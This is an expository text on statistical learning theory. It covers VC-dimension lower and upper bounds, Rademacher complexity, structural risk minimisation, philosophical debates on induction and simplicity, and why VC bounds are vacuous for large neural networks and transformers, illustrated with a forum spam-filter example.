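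Suppose a class shatters a set of 2m messages, and only these messages appear on a forum, all equally often. A fair coin toss decides the correct label of each message. Because the class shatters the set, some function in the class produces exactly these labels whatever the outcome, so the problem is realisable. A learning method is trained on m labelled draws from the forum. These cover at most half of the set, so with probability at least 1/2 a new message is not among them. The label of such a message came from a separate coin toss, so the training labels contain no information about it, and the method gets it wrong with probability 1/2. The method's expected error is therefore at least 1/4.

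This is an average over all the ways the coins could fall, so at least one fixed labelling gives the method an expected error of at least 1/4. On that labelling, let p be the probability that the error exceeds 1/8. The expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8. Since it is also at least 1/4, p must be at least 1/7.

So for any learning method and any sample size up to d/2, there is a realisable distribution on which the method has at least a 1-in-7 chance of an error of 1/8 or more. Filters that weight 10,000 listed words have VC dimension 10,001. A sample of 5,000 labelled messages is less than half of that, so no training method can guarantee an error below 1/8 with confidence above 6/7 on every forum.

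The bad distribution can depend on the method and on the sample size. Sutherland calls the result a "no free lunch" theorem because every method fails on some distribution. It does not imply that there is one forum on which all methods fail, or that a method that fails on a forum with 5,000 messages would still fail there with 50,000.

For larger samples, she modifies the distribution so that one message makes up most of the traffic and the other d − 1 shattered messages share a total probability of (d − 1)/4m. A sample then has a fair chance of missing at least half of the rare messages, and the earlier argument applies to them. The error therefore has a more than 1-in-100 chance of exceeding (d − 1)/32m. For the agnostic setting, she cites a textbook bound that gives at least a 1-in-64 chance of an excess error of √(d/320m) or more.

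For the ten-feature filter and 10,000 messages, this agnostic lower bound on the excess is 0.19 percentage points, while the upper bound from the VC inequality is 56 points. Both bounds scale as √(d/m), up to a logarithmic factor, but the actual worst case could lie anywhere between them.

### Learnability and finite VC dimension

Together, the upper and lower bounds show that a class of yes/no functions is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. If d is finite, the growth function is at most polynomial in m, so its product with e^(−mε²/8) tends to zero as m increases, and uniform convergence holds for every distribution. Empirical risk minimisation then PAC learns the class in the agnostic setting, and so also in the realisable one. If d is infinite, the class shatters sets of every size, and the coin-toss argument rules out PAC learning even in the realisable setting. Sutherland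 calls this equivalence the "fundamental theorem of statistical learning", a name she has seen only in one textbook.

The theorem implies that if some method can learn a class of yes/no functions from a bounded number of examples, then empirical risk minimisation can too. It also implies that the same classes are learnable in the realisable and agnostic versions of PAC learning, although the two versions require very different sample sizes. The sine-wave filters with one adjustable frequency and the convex sets in the plane both have infinite VC dimension, so neither class is PAC learnable.

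The results above concern guarantees that hold for every distribution. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also found the exact condition for uniform convergence under one particular distribution. Let H(m) be the average, over random samples of m cases, of the base-2 logarithm of the number of labellings that the class produces on the sample. Uniform convergence holds if and only if H(m)/m tends to zero as m grows.

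Convex sets illustrate the difference. If the cases are spread evenly around a circle, a convex set can pick out any subset of the sample, so H(m)/m stays at 1 and uniform convergence fails. If the source can produce only 1,000 different points, there are at most 2^1,000 labellings, so H(m) is at most 1,000 and the ratio tends to zero. Someone who knows enough about the source can therefore get a guarantee for a class that has none in general, but that knowledge has to come from outside the sample.

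### Enough data and feasible computation

The theorem does not limit the learner's computing time. The one-inclusion method, for example, uses a graph of all the labellings that the class can produce. For 10,000 messages and a class of VC dimension 11, the Sauer-Shelah lemma allows more than 10³⁶ labellings, too many to write down.

Some classes probably have no practical learning method. One example is the class of circuits (networks of logic gates) that can be described in at most R bits, where R is a polynomial in the number of input bits. There are at most 2^R such circuits, so the VC dimension is at most R and a polynomial number of examples is enough. A learner with unlimited time could try every circuit until one fitted the examples. Valiant's earlier argument from ciphers suggested that no fast method exists, since a circuit can compute an encryption function. Christiano and colleagues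 show, also from cryptographic assumptions, that this class lacks a weaker property that every efficiently learnable class has.

Such results concern the hardest distributions and are easy to over-interpret. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues published an intractability proof and concluded from it that AI systems created in the next few decades are extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind. Sutherland restates their theorem as follows. If a fast method could do noticeably better than guessing on every distribution that some circuit of limited size handles perfectly, then fast randomised algorithms would exist for all problems in the class NP, which few computer scientists believe. She accepts the theorem but not the conclusion. The theorem implies that every fast method fails on some distributions, but other distributions are trivial to learn, such as one where the right answer is always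 the same. It remains open whether human behaviour is among the learnable ones.

### Functions that return numbers

A reward model returns a number, so its mistakes can be large or small. A loss function measures their size, for instance as the squared difference between a predicted rating and the actual one. The expected loss on a new case replaces the true error, and the average loss on the sample replaces the sample error. We assume losses lie between 0 and 1.

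One way to extend the theory is to turn numbers into yes/no answers. We pair each case with a threshold and record whether a function's value on the case exceeds it. This turns each function in a class into a yes/no function of a case and a threshold, and the pseudo-dimension of the class is the VC dimension of these yes/no functions. Equivalently, it is the largest number of cases that can be given thresholds so that functions in the class lie above and below them in every combination. The class of constant functions has pseudo-dimension 1. If two cases have thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6, no constant lies below 0.3 and above 0.6, and any other pair of thresholds rules out a combination in the same way. Weighted sums of ten features plus a constant have pseudo-dimension 11, the same as the VC dimension of half-spaces in ten dimensions.

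A loss between 0 and 1 equals the probability that it exceeds a threshold drawn uniformly from that range. Each loss function therefore gives a yes/no function on pairs of case and threshold, with the value "yes" when the loss on the case exceeds the threshold. The expected loss is the probability of a "yes" on a random pair. Since averaging over the thresholds cannot increase the worst gap between sample and source, the worst gap for the losses is on average no larger than the worst gap for the yes/no functions. VC theory then applies, with the pseudo-dimension of the class of losses in place of d.

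Rademacher complexity is more direct. Toss a coin for each case in the sample to get random signs σ₁, …, σ_m, each +1 or −1, and find the function in the class whose values follow the signs most closely:

Rad = average over the signs of [ max over f of (1/m) × ( σ₁f(z₁) + … + σ_m f(z_m) ) ]

Here f(z) is the loss on case z. A class with a single function has complexity 0, because the signs cancel on average. A class of ±1-valued functions that can match every pattern of signs has complexity 1.

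The proof linking Rad to generalisation again uses a second sample and random swaps. Swapping the i-th cases of the real and second samples reverses the sign of the difference between their losses, so deciding each swap by a coin toss gives each difference a random sign. Bounding the two samples separately then gives a factor of 2. The worst excess of true loss over sample loss is therefore, on average, at most 2 × Rad, with Rad also averaged over samples. McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's, extends this bound on the average to a bound that holds for most samples. Replacing one case changes the worst excess by at most 1/m, so with probability 1 − δ the worst excess is at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) above its average. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, this adds 0.012 to the bound.

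For yes/no functions, Sutherland shows that the largest excess of true error over sample error, averaged over samples, is at most √( 2 ln Γ(m) / m ). For the ten-feature filter and 10,000 messages, this bound is 0.131, so at 95% confidence no function's true error exceeds its sample error by more than about 0.14. The VC inequality gave 0.28 for the same class and sample.

Chaining can remove the logarithm here as well. Mathiasen and colleagues give a bound on Rademacher complexity with explicit constants, which is 60√(d/m) for functions with values ±1. For the ten-feature filter this is about 2, although the complexity of such functions never exceeds 1. The bound improves on the one from counting labellings only when m/d has more than 780 digits.

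The larger gain is for functions whose weights are limited in size. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of features, the vector of weights has length at most B, and every vector of features has length at most C. Sutherland proves that the Rademacher complexity is at most BC/√m, which doesn't depend on the number of features. With B = 5, C = 1 and m = 10,000 cases, it is at most 0.05, whether there are ten features or ten million. The pseudo-dimension grows with the number of features, so it would give no useful bound for ten million.

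Talagrand also proved that applying a loss function to the scores multiplies the complexity by at most the steepest slope of the loss. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score in favour of the right answer, has a slope of at most 1. In the example, the largest amount by which true logistic loss exceeds sample logistic loss is therefore at most 0.10 on average. This guarantee does not cover the share of wrong decisions, because a tiny change in a score near the threshold can reverse a yes/no decision.

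### What the proof assumed

The swap step is valid only if every division of the pool is equally likely. The spammer who posts one advert 500 times breaks this condition, because random swaps would leave about half of the copies in each sample, and the forum hardly ever produces such a pair of samples. The second-sample step also requires the two samples to be independent, because the second serves as a fresh test of a filter picked using the first. The true error is an average over the source of the sample, so the guarantee covers only new cases from that source.

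As in the finite case, the owners must fix the class before they see the data. If they add an eleventh feature because of what they see in the sample, the count Γ(2m) for ten features no longer applies.

Hoeffding's and McDiarmid's inequalities require losses with a bounded range, and the margin of error grows in proportion to that range. For yes/no errors the range is 1. If most mistakes have a loss of 1 but a few have a loss of a million, the margin for the average loss is a million times as wide, and a sample of ten thousand cases may contain none of the mistakes with the larger loss.

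Vapnik and Chervonenkis also assumed that the largest gap over the class is measurable, meaning that its probabilities are well defined. This assumption can fail for uncountable classes, but it holds for any finite or countable class, including any class of functions that can each be stored on a computer.

The proof did not depend on the shape of the distribution, the training method, whether the class contains a good filter, or whether the labels are right. Each draw includes a label, and the true error is the rate at which a filter disagrees with the labels that the same process would give to new cases. If the moderators regularly mistake sarcasm for abuse, a filter with a low true error makes the same mistake.

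## What the theory says about induction and simplicity

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, and philosophers since David Hume in the eighteenth century have asked what justifies it. Many patterns have continued so far, but concluding that they will keep continuing is itself an induction, so experience can't justify induction without circularity. The VC inequality looks like progress on this problem because it is a theorem that connects errors on a sample with errors on messages nobody has seen.

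The theorem is about a method, though, not any particular result of using it. The guarantee's 95% probability applies before anyone draws the sample. Once the forum's owners have picked a filter with a sample error of 6%, its true error is a fixed number, and the theorem gives no probability for where that number lies. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, warns that such guarantees are easy to misread as giving one. In a sequel subtitled *Regularization*, Sterkenburg (2026) mentions two arguments that could justify a conclusion about the particular filter. Ronald Fisher would have said that either the sample error and true error are close or something exceptional has happened, and that we may reasonably dismiss the exceptional. Jerzy Neyman would have said that someone who always acts as if the errors were close will go wrong only a small fraction of the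 time. Both arguments depend on a principle that the mathematics doesn't supply.

### Good and bad hypothesis classes

Uniform convergence holds whether or not the class contains a good filter. With 100,000 messages and the ten-feature half-spaces, we can be 95% confident that every filter's sample error is within ten percentage points of its true error. If the best filter is wrong on 40% of new messages, none will have a sample error below 30%, and the owners will see that their class is unsuitable.

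A low true error is harder to guarantee, because it requires a good filter in the class. The true error of the chosen filter is the sum of two parts:

true error = lowest true error in the class + excess over that lowest error

Statisticians call these parts the approximation error and the estimation error. VC theory bounds only the estimation error. The approximation error depends on how well the class suits the forum, and no theorem bounds it for every forum.

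This is also how Sterkenburg interprets the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which every learning method fails on some distribution. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos used results of this kind against Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. He argued that for every domain where the simpler hypothesis is more accurate, there is another where the more complex one is. Sterkenburg agrees, but points out that empirical risk minimisation needs two inputs, a sample and a class of functions. The theorem shows that no fixed choice of class works for every distribution. It doesn't contradict the guarantee that, given enough data, the method will find nearly the best function in any class of finite VC dimension. Sterkenburg calls the justification this guarantee provides model-relative, because it depends on the chosen class.

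The owners still have to choose a hypothesis class, and if they must justify that choice without any prior assumptions, they face Hume's problem again. Sterkenburg accepts that the problem has no solution in this form. He follows pragmatists such as Charles Peirce, who held that inquiry starts from beliefs nobody now genuinely doubts and that the useful question is how to improve them. He concedes that this picture is tidier than practice, where people often find a class by trial and error and trust the result because it did well on separate test data.

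### The argument for simple classes

Sterkenburg derives a version of Occam's razor from these guarantees. A method can reliably find nearly the best function in a class only if the class has finite VC dimension, and for a given sample size the guarantee gets stronger as the dimension falls. If we want this guarantee, we therefore have a reason to express what we already know in a class of the lowest dimension that this knowledge allows. He calls this a means-ends argument because simplicity is a means to the guarantee, whether or not the world is simple.

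A class of functions can be simple in this sense even if every function in it is complicated. For example, three filters that each take a thousand pages to write down form a class of VC dimension at most 1. Judea Pearl noticed this in 1978, when he linked the credibility of hypotheses to the length of their descriptions. He wrote that simplicity played only an incidental part, because any other collection with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results.

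Sterkenburg still thinks that VC dimension measures a kind of simplicity. The length of a description depends on the language, so a hypothesis that is short in one language can be long in another, while the VC dimension of a class stays the same however we describe its functions. VC dimension can disagree with the number of parameters, since the class of sine waves with one adjustable frequency has infinite VC dimension. But that class can fit almost anything, so it is complex in an ordinary sense.

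Taken to its limit, the argument for smaller classes would recommend a class with a single filter, which has VC dimension 0 and leaves nothing to learn. A smaller class is a stronger assumption about where the good filters are, so what we know about the problem has to limit how small we make the class. Often we know too little to justify any class small enough for a useful bound.

### Structural risk minimisation

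Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed structural risk minimisation, which uses the data to help choose the class. Before seeing the data, we fix a sequence of classes, each containing the one before. We then find the function with the lowest sample error in each class, add to that error a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of the class, and choose the function with the lowest total.

The penalty is the margin from the generalisation bound, with one adjustment. All the classes must satisfy their bounds at once, so we divide the permitted failure probability δ among them. If class k has VC dimension d and receives a share w of δ, its penalty is

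√( (8/m) × ( d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/(wδ)) ) )

By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the bounds fails is at most δ if the shares sum to at most 1.

Suppose the owners have a list of 100 features and consider four classes of half-spaces, which use the first feature, the first three, the first ten and all 100. They have 100,000 messages, want 95% confidence and give each class a quarter of δ. The calculation might look like this, with invented sample errors.

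| Features used | VC dimension | Lowest sample error | Penalty (points) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 5.0 | 25.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 12% | 6.5 | 18.5% |
| 10 | 11 | 6% | 10.0 | 16.0% |
| 100 | 101 | 4% | 26.4 | 30.4% |

The owners choose the ten-feature filter, although a filter with 100 features makes fewer mistakes on the sample. The sum of the chosen filter's sample error and penalty is also an upper limit on its true error. If they had chosen the ten-feature class from the start, the penalty would have been less than a tenth of a point smaller, so not knowing the right class in advance raises the limit very little.

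The sequence can be infinite, as with polynomials of every degree. Sutherland (2024), in *Nonuniform Learning*, suggests giving class k the share 6/(π²k²), because these shares add up to 1. The search still ends, since at some point the penalty alone exceeds the best sum so far. Together, the polynomials form a class of infinite VC dimension, which rules out a PAC guarantee. Sutherland proves a weaker guarantee, that the true error of the chosen function exceeds that of any other function in the sequence by at most the other function's penalty plus a small term from Hoeffding's inequality. The sample size we need therefore depends on how far along the sequence the best function lies, which we don't know.

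She also warns against following the penalties literally. They come from loose bounds, so they are usually too large and favour small classes too much. People generally try several classes instead and compare the results on messages they have set aside.

### Safer or truer

None of this makes simple hypotheses more likely to be true. The one-feature class has a small penalty because its filters can fit few patterns by luck, and the penalty would be just as small if every filter were useless. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008), in a review of the book *Reliable Reasoning*, quote Vapnik's remark that even someone who knows the degree of the true polynomial must often choose a lower degree when data are scarce. The method can therefore select a hypothesis that we know to be false. They see nothing wrong with this when the aim is accurate prediction, but it is a serious defect in a method for finding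 true theories.

The philosopher John Norton goes further and argues that people who appeal to simplicity are relying on particular facts about the domain. On this view, it works to fit low-degree curves first where stronger or more probable processes happen to produce such curves. A general rule in favour of simplicity would then rely on what it is supposed to justify.

We can test the argument by changing the nesting. Suppose a filter looks only at the number of links in a message. If links come first on the owners' list, the filter belongs to the smallest class and has a penalty of 5.0 points. If links come last, it belongs only to the largest class and has a penalty of 26.4. The filter accepts the same messages either way, and both guarantees are valid, so the theory gives no reason to call the filter itself simple or complex. Sterkenburg grants that nothing in the theory determines which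 nesting to use.

But as with a single class, we can't change the nesting after seeing the data. Otherwise we could find a filter that fits the sample perfectly, put it in a class of its own first in the sequence, and claim a tiny penalty. Sutherland compares this restriction to a rule on a website where people compete to write the shortest program for a task. By default, the site bans languages written after the contest began.

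Sterkenburg argues in defence that a nesting can help a lot and can't do much harm. He considers 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best function lies in the 25th class, the limit on the estimation error is about half the limit for minimising sample error over the largest class. If it lies in the 100th, his formula gives a limit only about 2% higher. This doesn't help if the limit for the largest class was already too weak to use, so he adds that the class the method picks from shows how far we can trust the result. When it picks a function from an early class, the function's sample error is close to its true error, so we learn whether the function is good or bad. When it picks one from a late class, we know that the guarantee is weak and that our nesting probably suited the problem badly.

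This defence holds whichever nesting we choose, but it supports much less than people usually mean by Occam's razor. It justifies choosing the nesting before seeing the data and demanding a better fit from larger classes, but not believing the simpler of two theories that fit equally well, since another nesting could reverse the preference.

### Popper's falsifiability

Karl Popper also tried to explain the value of simplicity without assuming that the world is simple. In *Logik der Forschung* (1934) he argued that a scientific theory must risk refutation. For example, Einstein's theory predicted how far starlight would bend as it passed the sun, and a different result would have counted against it. Popper thought simple theories are valuable because they rule out more possible observations and so are easier to test.

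VC theory contains a similar idea. If a class shatters every sample, the claim that one of its functions fits the data rules nothing out. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009) examined the resemblance in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*. Popper had defined the dimension of a theory as the largest number d such that no set of d observations can refute it. His dimension and the VC dimension can be very different, even though their definitions sound alike.

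Half-planes have VC dimension 3. But Popper's dimension for the theory that a straight line separates two kinds of points is only 2, since three points on a line refute it if the middle one is of a different kind from the other two. For half-spaces in n dimensions, the VC dimension is n + 1, while Popper's stays at 2. Filters with ten features and filters with 10,000 are therefore equally falsifiable by his measure, although they need very different amounts of data. The gap is even larger for the sine waves, whose VC dimension is infinite but whose Popper dimension is at most 3, because no sine wave fits some labelings of the points 1, 2, 3 and 4.

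Corfield and colleagues consider whether Popper was just imprecise. If nobody can measure positions exactly, nobody can observe three points exactly on a straight line, and Popper's dimension agrees with the VC dimension for half-spaces. But Popper gave the theory that planets move in ellipses a dimension of five, even though three points on a straight line would refute it by his definition. He also linked dimension to the number of adjustable parameters and called sine curves simple, without asking how many points it takes to refute them.

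A more charitable explanation is that Popper was interested in a different activity, in which the scientist looks for counterexamples. Suppose someone claims that a flat boundary in a chart of weight, height and waist size separates women from men. Corfield and colleagues imagine a woman who weighs 60 kg, is 160 cm tall and has an 80 cm waist, and a man with measurements of 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm. A woman with measurements of 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm would refute the claim, because the three points lie on a straight line with the man's in the middle. In VC theory, the learner waits for random draws, and such a woman matters only in proportion to how common women like her are. Seldin and Schölkopf, in *On the Relations and Differences between Popper Dimension, Exclusion Dimension and VC-Dimension*, also suggest this contrast between active and passive learning as an explanation.

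Extending a theory to new cases also makes it more falsifiable in Popper's sense, because there are more opportunities to refute it. But the VC dimension, which is higher for less falsifiable theories, can only rise or stay the same, because the larger domain may contain larger sets that the class shatters.

Popper also refused to say that a theory becomes more probable by passing tests. Corfield and colleagues find nothing in the book about how far we may trust a well-tested theory's predictions, though we do trust astronomers to predict the next eclipse. Corfield and colleagues suggest that statistical learning theory could have filled this gap in a way Popper might have accepted, because it concerns how accurate a theory probably is, without claiming that the theory is probably true.

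### Reliability and the uniformity of nature

In *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni centre their account of induction on reliability, which they measure by the percentage of errors we should statistically expect from a method. The problem of induction then becomes, at least in part, the question of which methods have low expected error, which mathematics can help to answer. *Statistical Learning Theory as a Framework for the Philosophy of Induction* contrasts this approach with one in which a reasoner starts from a known subjective probability distribution and updates it. Statistical learning theory instead assumes an unknown objective distribution.

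They stress that structural risk minimisation is universally consistent, meaning that as the sample grows, its expected error approaches that of the best possible rule, whatever the distribution. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson reply that this guarantees nothing about any sample we will ever have, and that Vapnik's own case for the method rested on stronger bounds for samples of a given size. Sterkenburg uses a textbook example to show how weak a guarantee consistency can be. A method that memorises the labelled cases and answers 0 to everything else learns nothing about cases it hasn't seen, yet it is universally consistent whenever the possible cases can be listed one by one, as text messages can.

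A more basic reply is that the theory assumes what Hume asked us to justify. He argued that induction relies on nature being uniform, so that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. If old and new messages are independent draws from one fixed distribution, they resemble each other statistically by assumption. Sterkenburg agrees that this is a kind of uniformity assumption and adds that it doesn't solve the problem even if we grant it, because we still have to choose a class. The choice of class is easier to check than the uniformity assumption, since a bad class will produce high sample errors, but no sample drawn so far can show that tomorrow's messages will come from the same distribution. Harman and Kulkarni's answer to Hume therefore explains why some methods are reliable if the world is uniform in this sense, but gives no independent reason to think that it is.

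The assumption can also fail because of what we do with a prediction. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson imagine using structural risk minimisation to predict lung cancer from nicotine stains on people's clothes. The rule could be accurate because smokers have stained clothes and are more likely to develop the disease. If a government then made everyone wash their clothes, the stains would disappear but people would still get lung cancer. The bound on the rule's error would no longer apply, because the policy would have changed the distribution.

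## Why VC bounds say little about large neural networks

A filter can also be a neural network, which is made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, then adds the results and an adjustable constant. The most common design, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs this sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If we fix the arrangement of the units and count the constants as weights, the hypothesis class has one function for each setting of the weights.

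Such a class has finite VC dimension, so the VC inequality applies to it. But for networks of the size now in use, the dimension is so large that the bound is vacuous.

### The VC dimension of ReLU networks

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, determined the dimension almost exactly. For ReLU networks with W weights and L layers, the largest possible VC dimension d satisfies

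c · WL log(W/L) ≤ d ≤ C · WL log W

for some constants c and C. Practical networks have far fewer layers than weights, so the two sides grow at the same rate.

The upper bound comes from counting the labellings a network can produce on a fixed sample as its weights vary. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive on any example, the network's output on each example is a polynomial in the weights. A theorem by Hugh Warren limits how many combinations of signs a set of polynomials can have. Applying the theorem layer by layer limits the number of switching patterns, and then the number of labellings within each pattern.

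For the lower bound, Bartlett and colleagues built networks that store labels as the binary digits of their weights, much as the sine-wave filters store labels in their frequency. By their formulas, a network with 1,322 weights and 53 layers can shatter 10,000 cases. Each of 1,000 weights holds ten labels, and each case specifies which weight to read and which of its digits. The first layer picks out the weight, and the later layers extract its digits one at a time. More layers can read more digits, so the dimension grows with depth. If the units output only 0 or 1, they can't pass on the remaining digits, and the dimension is of order W log W at any depth.

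### A network with ten billion weights

A network with 10 billion weights and 98 layers is modest for a language model today. The explicit versions of the two bounds show that some architecture of this size has a VC dimension of at least 3.6 trillion, and that none exceeds 48 trillion. With a VC dimension of 3.6 trillion, the margin from the VC inequality stays above 100 percentage points until the sample reaches about 156 trillion labelled cases.

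The lower bound assumes weights of unlimited precision, and some weights in this example need 380 binary digits. Real networks often store a weight in 16 bits. The class then has at most 2^160,000,000,000 members, and the bound for finite classes is tighter than the VC inequality. It still requires 55 billion labelled messages before the margin falls below 100 percentage points, and 22 trillion for a margin of 5 points, both more than any forum's moderators will label.

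Adding weights also raises the VC dimension, and so the number of examples the bound requires, but larger networks usually do better in practice, as *VC Theory Overview* points out.

### Transformers

Language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Their attention layers let each position in the text collect information from other positions, usually through a weighted average with weights from a smooth function called softmax. Theorists often study hard attention instead, in which each position attends only to the highest-scoring positions.

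In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved bounds for transformers with hard attention that closely resemble those for ReLU networks. With texts of T tokens, the VC dimension is at most of order LW log(TW), and some transformers reach order LW log(TW/L). Their transformers have no layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most real ones include. Text length matters because the lower-bound construction uses the text as a table of label patterns, and a longer text has room for longer patterns. But with 10 billion weights, going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens raises the upper bound by only about 15%.

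Yang and colleagues also considered models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering. If the training examples show the whole chain, the number of examples needed again grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. But the factor LW remains, so the number is still enormous.

Softmax is harder to analyse because it involves exponentials, which Warren's theorem doesn't cover. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026) bounds the VC dimension by counting a transformer's operations and parameters, but states that the bound should be tighter. In *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026), Dooley, Yang and colleagues proved that for a transformer of fixed size the dimension grows at most like n⁴, where n is the input length. They also constructed transformers for which it grows at least in proportion to n. Their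 proof allows layer normalisation and weights of any precision.

These results are more informative about what transformers can express than about how well they generalise. For example, Dooley and colleagues consider yes/no functions of a text that depend only on how often each symbol occurs. With six symbols, the VC dimension of the class of all such functions grows like n⁵, where n is the length of the text. For long enough texts this exceeds any multiple of n⁴, so no transformer of fixed size can express all of these functions, even with different weights for each length.

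### Networks that fit random labels

A high VC dimension does not by itself show that a trained network could have fitted noise. Researchers already knew in the 1990s that networks can express very many functions, but they could still hope that training reaches only a small part of the class and that this part has a low VC dimension.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this hope in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks, and replaced the labels of the 50,000 training images with random ones. They trained several standard networks on these images with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The table gives their results without regularisation (the usual measures against overfitting).

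| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only slightly longer than on the true labels. Their accuracy on new images was about 10%, the same as guessing among ten categories. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels.

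The experiment rules out one explanation of the good results in the third column, that training can only reach functions too limited to fit noise. If a bound on the gap between true and sample error depends only on the network, the training method and the images, it must also hold for random labels, where the gap is about 90 percentage points. It therefore can't guarantee a smaller gap for the true labels. Zhang and colleagues apply this argument to the VC dimension and to Rademacher complexity, which must be close to its maximum of 1 if a class fits random labels. They also apply it to uniform stability, which measures how much the learned function changes when one training example is replaced, because this measure doesn't depend on the labels.

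One memorised labelling doesn't prove that the networks shatter all 50,000 images. But by the Sauer-Shelah lemma, a class that produces at least half of all yes/no labellings of 50,000 points has a VC dimension of at least 25,000, which is already far too high for a useful bound from 50,000 examples. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2m + k weights can fit any labels on m points with k coordinates each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 103,072 weights, less than a tenth as many as any network in the table has.

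Regularisation doesn't explain the results either. The small Inception network reached 89.05% on the true labels with two common regularisers, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, and still reached 85.75% without them. The larger network fitted about 90% of the random ImageNet labels even with its regularisers on. The one exception was AlexNet, which failed to fit the random CIFAR-10 labels with the penalty on large weights.

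The experiment doesn't contradict any theorem. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, stress that the networks don't meet the theorems' conditions. A method can succeed on a particular distribution even without a guarantee that covers every distribution. The experiment also doesn't rule out bounds that depend on the labels or the learned function, such as bounds based on how decisively the function classifies its training examples.

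Noisy labels create a further difficulty. Suppose the forum's moderators mislabel 10% of messages at random. A network that fits every label in the sample has a sample error of zero, but its true error is at least 10%, because nobody can predict the random mistakes. The gap between the two errors therefore stays at 10 points or more however many messages the owners collect. A bound on this gap can't show that such a network is nearly as good as possible, even when it is.

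### Near-perfect functions and the failure of uniform convergence

After 2016, many researchers looked for bounds that covered only the functions training finds. These bounds often depended on the size of the weights or how far the weights moved during training. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) questioned the whole approach.

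They first checked how two such bounds change with the amount of data. They trained a five-layer network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, updating the weights after each example. As the number of training examples m increased, the test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43, but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68, because training on more examples moved the weights further. This problem was less severe when each update used many examples.

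They then proved that in some cases no bound based on uniform convergence can work, even if it covers only the functions that training can find. Their simplest case is a linear classifier, which takes only a little arithmetic to follow.

Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two groups of features. The first is the signal, which equals 2yu for a fixed vector u of length 1/√m. The second is noise, made up of D independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 32/D, where D is much larger than m. Training starts from zero weights and takes one step, which sets the weights to the sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. The classifier predicts the sign of the weighted sum of an example's features, so it is right when that sum multiplied by the true label is positive.

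On a new example, the signal contributes 4 to this result. The noise contributes a random amount that is small when D is large, because the new noise is independent of the training noise. With D = 1,000m, the standard deviation of this amount is about 1, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training example, the signal again contributes 4, but the example's own noise is part of the weights, which adds about 32. The total is about 36, so the classifier is right on the training examples too.

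Suppose we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example but keep the signals and labels. The noise then contributes about −32 instead of 32, so the total is around −28 and the classifier gets every example wrong. Yet this reversed sample has the same probability as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero.

This prevents uniform convergence from giving a useful bound. Almost any sample the owners might draw has an equally probable reversed version, and training on that version would produce a classifier that is nearly perfect on new cases but wrong on every case in the owners' sample. The bound is allowed to fail on a small share of samples, but excluding that share would still leave most samples together with their reversed versions. So even among the functions that training finds, all of which have a true error below some small ε, the largest gap between true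 and sample error is at least 1 − ε.

A second experiment showed the same effect in a ReLU network trained to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.1. The network had 100,000 hidden units and up to about 65,000 training examples. Its test error fell as the training set grew. But when Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point radially onto the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that trained networks generally have a simple overall decision boundary with tiny irregularities near the training points, which hardly affect new cases but are enough to make uniform convergence fail.

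Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem doesn't apply to a purely one-sided version of uniform convergence, though they know of no easy way to obtain one. The misleading classifier in their proof looks far worse on the sample than it really is, whereas a generalisation bound only has to rule out functions that look better than they are. Nagarajan and Kolter also show that the PAC-Bayes bounds they examine, which are usually stated in one-sided form, give nearly vacuous guarantees in these examples. They don't rule out that uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation.

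Their result is also compatible with the theorem that ties PAC learnability to uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the theorem is about what learning a class requires in general, while the puzzle about networks involves a particular training method on a particular distribution.

### Explanations since then

Both papers are now a standard starting point. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) cites them in its opening survey and calls bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity or the size of the weights vacuous at practical scale. Much of the later work studies why training produces some functions that fit the data perfectly rather than others.

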